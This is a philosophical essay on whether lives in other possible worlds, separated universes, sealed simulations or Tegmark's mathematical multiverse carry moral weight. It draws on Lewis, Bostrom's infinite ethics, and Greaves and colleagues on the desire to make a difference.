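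This reflects Cresswell's conviction that a theory of possibility should have no moral implications. Kristie Miller disagrees, because combining an ethical theory with a different metaphysical picture can change which acts it implies are right. Step 4 is such an ethical theory. If Cresswell is right about what Lewis's worlds are, even someone who accepts step 4 has no drownings in other worlds to add up. But that is a big assumption, and Cresswell himself concedes that Lewis may be unable to distinguish other possible worlds from disconnected parts of the actual one.

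His defence also does not justify ignoring isolated parts of the actual world. Cresswell grants that if every possibility were realised in disconnected regions of actuality, the moral consequences Heller describes would follow. A bubble universe, if one exists, is such a region. A physicist who proposes one is claiming that it actually exists, so any suffering in it would be actual rather than merely possible.

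Other defenders of Lewis have used decision theory to challenge step 3. They compare Roz's situation to Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A perfectly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she foresaw that the person would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Lewis would take both boxes, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way. People who would take only the closed box point out that those who do so get $1 million.

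Now suppose, as in the simplified case, that Roz has one counterpart, who always does the opposite of what she does.

| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| Roz saves Righty | Two live | One lives, one drowns |
| Roz walks past | One lives, one drowns | Two drown |

Whichever column is correct, one more child lives if Roz saves Righty. Her choice is evidence of what her counterpart does but doesn't influence it. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should therefore save Righty, even if she adds up the good over every world.

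Heller had argued that it matters only that a rescue here makes a death there inevitable, whether or not the rescue causes the death. John Leslie reasoned similarly about a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe, holding that a man could ensure that a bird in the other half died by throwing a stone in his own. Two-boxers reject both arguments because they think only causal influence should guide a choice.

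The comparison has a weakness that Newcomb's problem lacks. If Roz and her only counterpart both save a child, no world contains the drowning, although the drowning was possible. Lewis's theory requires a world for every possibility, so it rules out this cell of the table and the one where both children drown. Defenders of the comparison therefore have to ask what would happen if the whole system of worlds were different, though Lewis held that it could not be. They do this with impossible worlds, which represent ways things could not be, ranked by how badly they break the laws of logic and metaphysics.

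In their ranking, a system where Roz's act forces her counterpart to do the opposite ranks below one where the counterpart acts independently, because Lewis denied that there are necessary connections between separate things. But a system with a missing possibility also violates one of Lewis's principles, and it is hard to see why that violation should be the smaller one. Even if the comparison succeeds, it does not support own-world utility. Roz can still give equal weight to children in every world, and she should base her choice on the difference her own act makes.

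The remaining defence starts from the largest concession, that Roz may do either when we consider everybody in every world. But people who say that she must save Righty are considering only actual people, and in that restricted sense their judgment is true. Step 6 would then be true as people ordinarily mean it and false in the unrestricted sense that conflicts with step 5. Some philosophers treat knowledge similarly. They think it is correct to say in ordinary conversation that a woman knows she has hands, but that it may no longer be correct once somebody raises the possibility that a demon is deceiving her.

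This allows a modal realist to talk about duty as other people do, but it does not explain why we may leave out non-actual people. A host who says that everyone has eaten may be right about her guests, but she has not shown that hungry people outside the house do not matter. The defence works for those who share Lewis's moral outlook and so have little reason to care about the unrestricted judgment. Someone who cares equally about everybody will still want to know what is special about our world.

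### Whether the edge of a world matters morally

Lewis himself appealed to loyalty to explain why only one's own world counts, but loyalty also weakens with distance within a world. Nolan finds that Lewis thought people could legitimately decline to make great sacrifices for distant strangers, even though those strangers share their world. If a lack of ties explains why evils in other worlds do not count, it should also make evils in a galaxy a billion light years away count for very little. Lewis could accept that, since he already thought ordinary ethics too universal. His view is therefore a poor model for someone who gives equal weight to every life in her own world and none to lives outside it.

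Someone who holds that only our own world counts needs some fact about the boundary between worlds to justify that view. Suppose two people have the same toothache, one a trillion light years away in our world and the other in a different world. We cannot affect either of them, and neither can affect us. The only relevant difference is that the first person is at some distance from us, while the second has no spatial relation to us. People who discount suffering because it is far away at least appeal to a familiar feeling. That feeling doesn't support this view, which counts the far-off toothache in full and dismisses the one that isn't at any distance from us.

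The boundary makes more sense for Lewis's own purpose. He hoped to explain possibility without presupposing it, so he needed to define a world without using the word "possible", and he used spatial and temporal relations to do so. Even for that purpose, the definition is controversial. It implies that no single world could contain two disconnected spacetimes, and *Possible Worlds I* reports Phillip Bricker's objection to that result. In Bricker's version of modal realism, one possible world can consist of several spacetimes that have no spatial or temporal relation to each other. If he is right, our world might include a universe outside our spacetime, and "my spacetime" and "my world" would no longer mean the same thing.

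Futility is a better reason than loyalty for ignoring Lewis's other worlds. Nobody in any world could have made the whole system of worlds different, so there is no point in deliberating about it. But nobody on Earth can help the inhabitants of a galaxy beyond the cosmological horizon either, and they belong to our world. Futility excuses people from trying to help in both cases. The excuse no longer applies once someone can create a universe.

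### A universe that separates from ours

Suppose a physicist can press a button to create a universe that contains a million miserable people and immediately loses contact with ours. She has bet a colleague ten dollars that the button works, and he will pay if it lights up. Each miserable life is worth minus one point, and her winnings are worth a tiny positive amount.

If a person's own world ends where causal contact ends, the million lives add nothing to the sum, and pressing the button gives the higher own-world utility. Lewis's definition implies the opposite. Under it, two things are worldmates if they are related in time, and the new universe begins after the physicist's breakfast. This relation still holds after the universes separate because a possible world, as Adams notes, is a complete history rather than a momentary stage of one, so it includes the moment of creation and everything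 after it. The victims therefore belong to the physicist's world, and pressing the button lowers the sum by a million points.

The same reasoning applies to anything anyone could create. A created thing comes after the act that created it, so it belongs to its creator's world as Lewis defines worlds. His boundary therefore excludes only lives that nobody here could have produced or affected. Someone who counts every life inside it will rank her options just as an existence-counter does, provided that the unaffected lives add the same finite amount to each option. In that case, believing that other-worldly suffering has no weight will never change what she does.

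Ceasing to count what happens in a world once causal contact ends does make a practical difference, and some of the consequences are hard to accept. Suppose the new universe stays in contact with ours for a year, and the physicist can choose whether a painful epidemic strikes its inhabitants in the last month of contact or the month after. The same people would suffer equally in either case. But for someone who stops counting when contact ends, postponing the epidemic by a month would be as good as preventing it.

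A supporter of this boundary could try to condemn the physicist by appealing to the other part of Lewis's reply, about what we ourselves do. She presses the button in our world, and a decent person does not want to be someone who creates misery. Ethical theories can accommodate such aims. Nolan discusses agent-relative theories, in which different agents have different goods to promote. But creating this universe is worse than creating one full of rocks only because people in it suffer. If their suffering didn't matter, the physicist would have nothing to be ashamed of. The appeal to her conduct therefore counts the sealed lives, at least when she creates them, which is close to difference-only evaluation.

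A sealed simulation on local hardware falls inside its owner's world under either boundary, so neither supports the narrow reading of own-world utility. An owner who wants to disregard the simulated lives therefore needs a reason that concerns simulation itself. It is less clear what "one's own world" would mean for an agent who was herself part of a simulation.

### The experience machine

One possible reason is that life in a simulation lacks contact with reality. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the usual test of how much people care about such contact. The machine gives anyone who plugs in the experience of a wonderful life, and Nozick asks whether you would choose it over your real one. If only the quality of experience mattered, and the machine offered better experiences, you should plug in. Many people do not want to, which suggests that they care about something besides how their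 lives feel.

Dan Weijers (2014) gave undergraduates a version of Nozick's original case in paper surveys with roughly 80 participants each. Only 16 per cent chose to plug in. This may support Nozick less strongly than it appears to, because the scenario starts people off in the real world and asks them to abandon it. They may have refused because they didn't want to give up the life they already had, as people often don't, whatever the alternative is.

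Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the starting point by asking people to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and to say whether they would leave. When real life meant being a prisoner in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, 87 per cent stayed in the machine and 13 per cent left. In versions without the prison, respondents split roughly evenly. If people valued reality above all else, many more should have left. But about half of the respondents in those versions chose an unfamiliar reality over the only life they had known, so attachment to the status quo cannot fully explain the reaction either.

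The prison result is the least informative of these figures, because a person can value contact with reality a great deal and still refuse to live in a cell to have it. Asking people to imagine that their present life comes from a machine built for pleasure creates a subtler problem. Their present life includes things like tax forms and back pain, so they may conclude that the world outside must be dreadful if this is the pleasant alternative.

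Weijers tried to reduce the effect of familiarity by including cases in which the person has already spent time in both the machine and reality, and has had the best experiences in the machine and the worst in reality. Between about 30 and 55 per cent then chose the machine, depending on the version, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's original case. This suggests that starting in reality had inflated the earlier refusals. In some versions, respondents were judging what would be best for somebody else. In most versions, a large share of respondents still preferred reality. The samples were small and consisted of students, so these percentages are a rough guide to what people in general think.

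It is also unclear whether respondents were rejecting simulation itself or loneliness and deception, because De Brigard's description does not specify whether the people inside the machine are conscious, or how far one is mistaken about one's surroundings. A man alone among crude imitations of people, who believes that one of them is his loving wife, is missing something that most of us want. He may be missing much less if he shares a simulated city with thousands of conscious neighbours, since his friendships are then real, and when he believes that there is milk in the fridge, he may be right about the simulated milk in his simulated fridge.

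A cleaner comparison would hold the experiences fixed. Suppose you could have Einstein's actual life, or one that felt exactly the same but in which the data were fake and there was no family. Nearly everyone would presumably choose the real one. But a person loses nothing in experience by choosing it, so even someone who thought it only slightly possible that reality matters should do so. To find out how much a person values reality, we would have to make the false life more and more pleasant until they changed their mind.

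These experiments concern what people want for their own lives or, in a few cases, what would be best for another individual. None of them tests whether lives in a sealed simulation have any worth. A woman might refuse the experience machine for herself and still be horrified to learn that her brother was inside one that gave him nothing but pain. She can believe that contact with reality is one of the things that make a life go well and still think that a happy life without it is good and a wretched one bad. The narrow reading requires the stronger claim that neither life counts at all.

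The inhabitants of the sealed simulation may have what the computer's owner wants for herself. They can have conscious companions and investigate the regularities of their world. The lack of contact between them and the owner is mutual, and nobody takes it as a sign that her life is worthless. A survey about own-world utility would have to ask people what they would give up to create or prevent lives that they would never hear of again. Tomasik's poll on laboratory universes came closer to this than the experience machine does, because his respondents were judging universes that other beings would have to live in.

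## The view that only the difference one makes counts

The physicist who created a million miserable people to win ten dollars did something terrible. Under difference-only evaluation, it was terrible because those people suffer as a result of what she did. It doesn't matter whether their universe stayed in contact with ours for a century or a microsecond.

Own-world utility counts only what happens in the agent's own world, while difference-only evaluation counts only the effects of an act, wherever they occur. If a stranger across town recovers from a fever without anyone's help, the recovery raises the own-world utility of everyone in that world but adds nothing to the difference-only score of anything they did. But if someone creates a happy universe and then loses contact with it, that universe still adds to the score of creating it.

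### When the total is infinite

As long as all totals are finite, difference-only evaluation and existence-counting utility can rank acts in the same order, as they did for the computer's owner. Existence-counting has a problem if the universe is infinite, which modern cosmology leaves open. If space is infinite and contains galaxies like ours throughout, infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones already exist.

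Existence-counting utility gave the owner's simulation W + D + 1,000 points and the rescue W + D + 10, with D standing for lives beyond anyone's reach. If D is infinite and positive, then

W + ∞ + 1,000 = ∞ = W + ∞ + 10.

The owner can't cancel D from both sides, because ∞ − ∞ has no definite value. If the distant worlds contain infinite suffering as well as infinite happiness, D is ∞ − ∞, and neither act has a total. In either case, the sum gives her no reason to prefer the simulation to the rescue, or the rescue to setting fire to the hospital. *Infinities In Ethics* (steven0461 et al.) gives the example of saving the whales, where there will be infinitely many whales whether you save them or not.

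If she gives an infinite universe any probability q above zero, and the infinite case would be good on balance, the expected total of each act is q × ∞ plus a finite amount. That sum is infinite even if q is one in a billion.

Own-world utility does not always avoid this problem. By Lewis's definition, every galaxy, however distant, belongs to our world, so W would be infinite too. The problem also differs from the indifference argument against modal realism, where no act could change what exists across all the worlds. Here the rescue leaves ten more people alive, but adding their lives to an infinite total does not increase it.

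### Bostrom's causal approach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this problem "infinitarian paralysis", and in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) he examined several ways out of it. In his causal approach, an agent evaluates only the changes her act causes and ignores the value of the world as a whole. Let vᵢ(a) be the value at location i if she performs act a, and vᵢ(0) the value there if she does nothing. The score of the act is then

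Δ(a) = Σ [vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(0)].

The two terms are equal at every location she cannot affect, so the bracket is zero there. If she can affect only finitely many locations, and each by a finite amount, the sum is finite. The simulation again scores 1,000 and the rescue 10, however many galaxies there are.

Bostrom objected that nobody can be certain that an act has only finite effects. For instance, physics may turn out to allow life to continue forever, in which case a choice made today could affect infinitely many people. *On infinite ethics*, an online essay, says we might influence infinitely many people or other bearers of value either causally, which needs stranger physics than we have, or acausally, through links between our choices and events that we do not cause.

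Suppose the owner thinks her act has some chance, however small, of causing infinite good. Its expected score is then infinite. If every available act has such a chance, all the scores are infinite and the paralysis returns. If only one does, it outranks any act with a finite benefit, even the certain rescue of a billion people. Bostrom called this second problem fanaticism. Carlsmith (2022) writes in *A Stranger Priority?* that infinite ethics directs attention away from finite impacts, even astronomical ones, and towards infinite ones. The difficulty is especially awkward for isolated worlds because Linde thought a laboratory universe would go on to generate infinitely many more, so the causal approach counts such a universe but may be unable to score it.

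Bostrom also warned that repairs to theories that add up value can erode the intuitions that made those theories attractive. The causal approach is open to this charge. A utilitarian who pays for a village well usually does so because she thinks giving the villagers clean water makes the world better. If she adopts the causal approach because the world's total value cannot change, she can still say that her contribution is positive, but she has given up her original reason for making it.

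The formula does not force her to give it up. She can read Δ as comparing two possible worlds, one with the well and one without, by adding up the differences at each location. On that reading, the world with the well is better, regardless of who paid for it. Paralysis gives her a reason to calculate with differences, but no reason to care specially about the differences she makes.

### Caring about outcomes and caring about one's contribution

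In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that wanting things to go better and wanting to make a difference oneself can lead to different choices. A purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better, while a person with difference-making preferences prefers the option in which she makes the bigger improvement. Benevolent people who agree about what is good share an aim, but people who want to make the biggest difference do not, because each wants the difference to be their own.

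The simplest conflict arises when "making a difference" means being the direct cause. In their example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to rescue the child, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. The same could happen with a sealed simulation. If two programmers race to start identical programs on the only available computer, the winner directly causes 1,000 happy lives, although the loser would have produced them a second later.

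Greaves and colleagues therefore turn to a better measure, used in Bostrom's formula, which compares the outcome of an act with the outcome of doing nothing. The winning programmer scores zero by this measure, because the lives would have existed anyway, and Jacinta does better by letting Abdullah jump. But caring about this measure can still lead to objectionable wishes. Suppose Jon hears of a landslide in a nearby town. If it is severe, he can save six people and 14 will still die; if it is mild, he can save two and one will still die. If he wants above all to make the largest difference, he should hope for the severe landslide.

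The wish looks absurd when applied to a person's own health. Someone with a severe illness might lose 20 years of life but regain six through therapy, while someone with a mild illness might lose three years and regain two. Nobody would hope for the severe illness just to regain more years, since they would die 13 years earlier.

Jon's wish does no harm, since he can't choose the size of the landslide. If he could, its victims would count among the effects of his choice, and causing a severe landslide would be rated badly. Someone who applies difference-only evaluation solely to the acts open to him also need not prefer either landslide. Greaves, in a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, grants that concentrating on what one can control is natural and useful. The harder cases involve uncertainty.

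### Aversion to risk in one's own contribution

If total value is finite, an agent who maximises the expected difference she makes will make the same choices as one who maximises expected total value. Problems arise when she is also risk averse. A person is risk averse about a quantity if she prefers a guaranteed amount of it to a gamble with the same average. For example, someone who is risk averse about money would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150.

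Charitable donors often seem to feel that only the difference they make counts. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and thinks that each of two health charities has a 50 per cent chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives everything to one, he has a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money may reduce that chance to 25 per cent, but it does slightly less good on average than giving everything to the better charity. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that people reason like this is anecdotal.

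To see what is wrong with such reasoning, suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten happy people exist on a planet that nobody here can reach. An agent can choose option A, which creates ten happy lives whichever way the coin lands, or option B, which creates none on heads and 22 on tails. The numbers are adapted from an example by Greaves and colleagues, who did not put the background lives on a distant planet.

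| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Happy lives if the agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Total with A | 20 | 10 |
| Total with B | 10 | 22 |
| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 22 |

Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the difference she makes, which is a standard way to represent risk aversion. Option A gives her √10, or about 3.16. Option B gives her half of √22, or about 2.35, so she chooses A. She would prefer A unless B created more than 40 lives on tails.

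For anyone who cares about how many happy people there are, B is better. A gives an even chance of 10 or 20 happy people, and B gives an even chance of 10 or 22. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals, which decision theorists call stochastic dominance. So someone who is risk averse about the total should also prefer B. B looks riskier only to someone who leaves out the people on the distant planet. Those people don't affect which option has the higher expected total, but they matter to an agent who is concerned about risk.

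Another case, also adapted from the paper, shows how the people affected can lose out. Rio and Renzo are doctors in different villages, and each has four dying patients. The safe drug will save two patients in each village, whom the doctor picks by lot, but leaves each of them with an injury that takes away a quarter of the value of a life, so each doctor who uses it does 1.5 lives' worth of good. The risky drug works against only one of two strains of the disease. Each village has a different strain, and nobody knows which one the drug cures, so it will save all four patients in one village and none in the other.

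If both doctors score themselves by the square root of the difference they make, the safe drug scores √1.5, or about 1.22, for each doctor. The risky drug has an even chance of scoring √4 or nothing, which averages 1, so both choose the safe drug. Four patients survive with injuries, a total of three lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky drug, four patients would certainly have survived in good health. The safe drug also gives each of the eight patients worse prospects, since they have an even chance of surviving with either drug but will be injured if the safe drug saves them.

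Benevolent people can also fail to get the best result. Two friends who want to have lunch together may each guess wrongly where the other is going. Greaves and colleagues reply that false beliefs explain that failure, and a phone call would prevent it. Rio and Renzo, however, could share everything they know and each would still prefer the safe drug. Greaves and colleagues concede that their argument is not conclusive, because someone might deny that benevolence has to lead groups to good results. That denial does little to defend the doctors' preference, since even Rio's own patients would have better prospects if he cared about them rather than his record.

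Aversion to unknown probabilities can do similar damage. In another of the paper's examples, two people each choose one of two urns to bet on. One bets on black and the other on red, and a single draw from each urn settles all bets on it. The first urn is half black and half red, and a winning bet on it saves ten lives. The proportions in the second urn are unknown, and a winning bet on it does slightly more good, say 10.5 lives' worth. If both choose the second urn, exactly one of them wins, so 10.5 lives' worth of good is certain. But a cautious bettor might assume that her own colour has only a 40 per cent chance in the second urn. She would then expect 4.2 lives' worth of good from it, against five from the first. If both bettors reason this way, they choose the first urn and save only ten lives.

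### Repairing the view

Difference-makers can measure differences in another way. *Better difference-making views*, an online reply to this line of criticism, describes one way, which is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin case, doing nothing gives 0 or 10 happy people, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 22. After sorting, A improves on doing nothing by 10 in both positions, and B by 10 in the first and 12 in the second. The agent now prefers B, however much she dislikes risk.

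This solves the problem, but to sort the outcomes she has to know how many people might exist on the distant planet. Difference-only evaluation was originally attractive because it let her ignore them. If there are infinitely many people in the background, every total is infinite, so sorting the outcomes does not help.

The same reply suggests not treating inaction as the special baseline. An agent could, for example, compare A directly with B instead of comparing each with doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues agree that this would avoid their particular objections, but they think that, combined with risk aversion, it would lead to cycles, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also doubt that this is what people usually mean by "making a difference".

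A third option is for people to care about the difference they make as a group. If Rio and Renzo were averse to risk in their joint contribution, they would both choose the risky drug, because doing so guarantees that four patients survive in good health. But there is no obvious reason to limit the group to two doctors, and if it includes everyone who can affect the outcome, its members are close to caring about the outcome itself.

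### Making a difference as a personal aim

The arguments so far are about benevolence, but a difference-maker might reply that she also wants her life to be meaningful. A novelist who hopes to write a great book will not be satisfied to hear that somebody else has written one, and nobody thinks she is confused about the value of literature. Greaves and colleagues discuss this reply at length and allow that a wish for a meaningful life makes sense of all their cases, including Jacinta's and Jon's.

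This view also explains why the risk of making no difference oneself can matter so much. A donor who helps protect children from malaria may feel that she has done something significant with her life. If she instead gives the money to reduce the risk of human extinction, and it almost certainly makes no difference, she may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. The philosopher Bradley Monton argued on such grounds that an altruist is not rationally required to maximise expected value when the chance of success is tiny.

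Greaves and colleagues question whether the wish for meaning is coherent in people who expect to find that meaning in being benevolent, though they do not claim that every departure from benevolence is wrong. If Rio thinks his life is worthwhile because he helps his patients, it is strange for him to seek meaning by choosing the drug that is worse for them. This reply applies to donors who describe themselves as trying to do the most good, as many difference-makers do, but not to the novelist or to a donor who openly wants a personal achievement.

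I think the reply successfully defends some personal aims, but it does not support the claim that lives one does not affect have no value. The novelist can want to write her own book and still think it good that other great books exist. Likewise, someone might dream of starting a happy universe and also hope that people are happy in universes she had nothing to do with. Her special interest in her own universe is about her, and the people in the others are just as happy whether or not she created them.

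### Other ways to compare infinite worlds

A defender of the causal approach could still point out that the criticism depends on finite totals. If infinitely many happy people exist whichever way the coin lands, every total in the table is infinite, and B no longer obviously dominates A. The strength of this answer depends on whether infinite worlds can be compared other than by their totals.

One candidate, expansionism, starts from a point in space and time and adds up the value in a region that grows outward from it. According to the conference abstract *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, one world is better than another if its total moves ahead of the other's and stays ahead as the region keeps growing. For the computer's owner, the world with the simulation is ahead by 990 points once the region includes both the machine and the hospital, and nothing further out changes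 the gap. An existence-counter can therefore escape paralysis in this case without treating her own contribution as special.

This method counts a galaxy beyond the cosmological horizon in full, because the expanding region eventually includes it whether or not anyone can send a signal there. But a region that spreads through our space and time would never reach Lewis's other worlds, or a universe with no spatial or temporal connection to ours. Counting them would require an additional rule for combining separate regions.

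Expansionism also implies that location matters morally, an idea consequentialists have traditionally rejected. Suppose infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones live in an endless row of houses starting here. If two happy people come before each miserable one, the running total of wellbeing rises without limit. If the same people swap houses so that two miserable ones come before each happy one, the total falls without limit, even though nobody's life has become better or worse. Those who find this unacceptable may have to say that some infinite worlds cannot be compared.

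Discounting makes location matter even more. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) mentions exponential time discounting as one way to avoid paralysis. If value in each year is weighted at a fixed fraction δ of the previous year's weight, with δ below one, a constant value v per year forever adds up to a finite total, v/(1 − δ). Discounting by distance can work the same way. The number of galaxies at distance r grows roughly with r², but an exponential discount eventually shrinks faster than r² grows, so infinitely many evenly spread galaxies can have a finite total value.

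The drawback of discounting by distance is that a person's happiness counts for less merely because she lives far away. Suppose the weight of a life halves with every billion light years. Yudkowsky's colonists, ten billion light years from here, would then each count for 1/1,024 of a person on Earth. Using the earlier figures, a 40 per cent chance of 10,000 happy colonists falls from 4,000 points to about four, far below the 1,000 points for rescuing people at home. A sealed simulation in the next room would keep nearly all of its weight. The formula doesn't define a weight for a universe that isn't at any distance from ours, and setting that weight to zero would be a further decision.

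## If every possible pattern already exists

So far the computer's owner has assumed that the thousand simulated people will exist only if she runs the program. Some physicists and philosophers would deny this, because they think a simulated life is a mathematical pattern and every mathematical pattern already exists. If they are right, existence-counting utility gives her no reason to run the simulation, because the same lives exist whatever she does.

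### Tegmark's mathematical universe

In *The Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2007) starts by assuming that an external reality exists completely independently of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or a future supercomputer, so it could not rely on words like "particle", which people understand through human experience. Tegmark calls such words baggage. A description without them contains only abstract entities and the relations between them, which he calls a mathematical structure.

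Tegmark holds that two structures are the same structure if their entities and relations match one to one. For example, the sum of two even numbers or two odd numbers is even, and the sum of an even and an odd number is odd. Writing 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd" changes the labels but not the pattern of relations. So on this view, if the physical world exactly matches some mathematical structure, it is that structure.

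That leaves the question of why this structure should exist physically when others do not. Tegmark answers that every structure does, and he calls the whole collection the Level IV multiverse. Levels I to III contain regions of space too far away to see, regions where the effective laws of physics differ, and the branches of quantum mechanics. Level IV adds every structure with different fundamental equations. Tegmark describes it as a mathematical version of Lewis's modal realism.

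Level IV does not include everything people can imagine. For example, without the human connotations of its words, "God created Adam and Eve" describes only three elements, one of which has a certain relation to the other two. Tegmark also suggests that only computable structures exist, meaning those whose relations a computer could work out in finitely many steps. He admits that nearly all successful theories of physics break this rule, because they use continuous quantities.

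A critic can accept that mathematics describes the world completely and still deny that the world is mathematics, since the world might be made of something that has a mathematical structure but isn't itself a structure. Tegmark replies that any extra ingredient would have no observable effects. But how a toothache feels might be such an ingredient, since a list of relations seems to leave it out. If so, Level IV would contain the structure of every toothache without any pain, and a physical computer might supply the pain.

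### A simulation as a display

If a conscious being could live in the Game of Life, someone who ran the right starting pattern on a large enough computer would seem to bring that being into existence. According to *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Tegmark's view implies that the being has its experiences even if nobody builds the computer. The blog post *We're not in a simulation* compares a simulator to a pocket calculator, since the number 42 exists both before the calculator shows it and after somebody clears the screen.

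Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) treats "exists" much as Lewis treated "actual". For Drescher, the word points to the speaker's own surroundings, so only our universe "exists", but nothing else makes it special among the mathematically possible ones. On that usage, if the program were run, its owner could correctly say that the simulated people exist, but nothing would change for them.

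Tegmark asks whether a simulation needs to run at all. The inhabitants' sense of time does not depend on how fast the computer works, and a computer could store the entire history of their world instead of calculating it moment by moment. Because the laws of physics greatly compress such a history, a complete description of our universe, with all its quantum branches, would probably fit on a memory stick. Tegmark finds it absurd that the stick's existence could determine whether the universes it describes are real. Even if it did, some of those universes would contain an identical stick, which would support its own existence.

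The last point is weak, since a stick and a universe that depend on each other could equally well both fail to exist. The rest of the argument will persuade only people who think a stored history is enough for experience. Someone who thinks experience requires a process will believe the stick describes conscious lives without producing any.

As with Lewis's worlds, the same reasoning applies to the hospital, because some structure already contains the ten patients' recovery. Anyone who uses Level IV to dismiss the simulated people has to explain why the same argument doesn't justify dismissing the patients.

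### Weights in place of existence

The main way to avoid this conclusion is to give patterns different weights, or measure. Let m(s) be the measure of a pattern s and v(s) its value. The value of everything is then

V = Σ m(s) × v(s).

Even if an act cannot change which patterns exist, it may still change V by changing their measure. Tegmark asks whether a universe that already exists would exist "more" if somebody also simulated it on a computer, but he doubts that it would.

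He mentions one natural way to assign measure, which is to give a structure that takes n bits to describe a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This is the same formula that gave physical theories their starting probabilities in Yudkowsky's discussion of Occam's razor. Simpler structures therefore get more measure. A world that takes 10 bits to describe gets 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, which is eight times the weight of a world that takes 13 bits (2⁻¹³, or 1/8,192).

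Suppose that people in the 10-bit world build a computer and simulate the 13-bit world on it. The simulated lives then have a second description, which specifies the 10-bit world and adds a pointer to the computer's location. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) describes an ordinary person's experiences in the same way, as the laws of nature plus a pointer to one location in the universe. If a pattern's measure is the sum over all its descriptions, the simulation adds weight to the lives inside it, by an amount that depends on the length of the pointer.

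| Length of the pointer | Weight added to the simulated lives | Effect on their original weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2⁻¹² | Triples it |
| 3 bits | 2⁻¹³ | Doubles it |
| 6 bits | 2⁻¹⁶ | Adds one eighth |
| 20 bits | 2⁻³⁰ | Adds less than a thousandth of one per cent |

Pointing to one machine in a large universe would take far more than 20 bits, so simulating a world that is already easy to describe adds almost nothing to its measure. For a complicated world, though, a simulation can provide nearly all the measure of the people in it. If the world takes 1,000 bits to describe directly, but a 10-bit world contains a simulation of it that takes 300 bits to find, the simulation has a weight of 2⁻³¹⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the direct description.

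Measure also affects the choice between the simulation and the hospital. Suppose pointing to a simulated person takes seven more bits than pointing to a patient, because the description has to specify both the computer and the person's location in its memory. Each simulated life then gets 1/128 as much weight as a patient's, so the thousand lives are worth about 7.8 patients and the hospital is the better choice. With six extra bits, they would be worth about 15.6 patients, and the simulation would be better. Nobody knows how many bits a real case would take.

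The bit counts also depend on the description language, and Tegmark knows of no obvious candidate for the right one. In another programming language, the complex world might take 10 bits and the simple one 13. Matolcsi points out that in some contrived language, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door" is a very short program. Defenders of simplicity weighting reply that switching languages changes the weights by at most a constant factor, which matters less as evidence accumulates. That helps with predictions but is little help in deciding how much the people in a sealed simulation count, because they send out no evidence and their importance is not a prediction that evidence could correct.

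Saying that the owner "adds" measure raises another difficulty, because mathematical structures do not change, and Level IV contains both a world where she runs the program and one where she does not. The total V over all structures is therefore constant, so the indifference argument against modal realism may apply again. Following updateless decision theory, a defender can reply that the owner's decision determines the result of a calculation, and therefore what the simple world contains.

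### Facts about reality or degrees of care

The formula for V leaves open what measure is. Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four interpretations. If only one world is real, the weights could represent beliefs about which one it is. If all worlds are real, they could represent a person's beliefs about which one she is in. They could also measure how real each world is, a quantity sometimes called "reality fluid". Or they could represent how much a person cares about each world.

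Dai thought all four involve an arbitrary choice of weights, because nobody has any information about the worlds before observing anything. He leaned towards the last, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

We cannot tell from choices alone which interpretation is right. Expected utility multiplies a weight by a value, so a world with weight 1/8,192 and value 8 contributes as much as a world with weight 1/1,024 and value 1. Someone who believes the complex world is an eighth as real as the simple one will therefore make the same decisions as someone who believes both are fully real but cares an eighth as much about the complex one.

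In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, another 2009 post, Dai went further and suggested that people might have preferences about mathematical structures directly, "in which case there is no need for them to exist 'physically'". Whether Level IV is real would then make no difference to what such people should do.

The obvious objection is that caring seems to decide what is real. A commenter on Dai's first post complained that a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste. He asked why anyone should give extra weight to simple worlds, where he might die, rather than adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything goes as he wants.

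On Dai's view, all the worlds exist whether or not anyone cares about them, but much else depends on preference, including which futures to prepare for. The air in a room has always obeyed the laws of fluid dynamics. In some worlds with exactly that past it keeps doing so, and in others a dragon is about to appear. If the weights given to worlds only express how much a person cares about them, someone who prepares for the dragon has made no factual mistake. Contradictory worlds raise a similar worry. They ought to get no weight because they cannot exist, and it would be strange if the reason were that nobody cares about them. A defender can avoid that result by allowing weights only for consistent structures, which keeps possibility a matter of fact.

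Dai asked the commenter whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real. If his behaviour would hardly change, Dai argued, he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point, but suggested that his memories gave him another reason not to change his behaviour. He had tried wishing for things when he was younger, and it had not worked.

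His memories cannot settle the matter, because they fit endless worlds in which wishing starts to work tomorrow, and he needs weights to dismiss those worlds. Dai's lottery question is effective against someone who claims to have the wishful prior. It doesn't show that the prior is wrong, and an agent who really had it could buy the tickets without contradicting himself. In the 2022 post *what does probability really mean*, another LessWrong member had reservations about the caring interpretation but had the impression that many people there preferred it.

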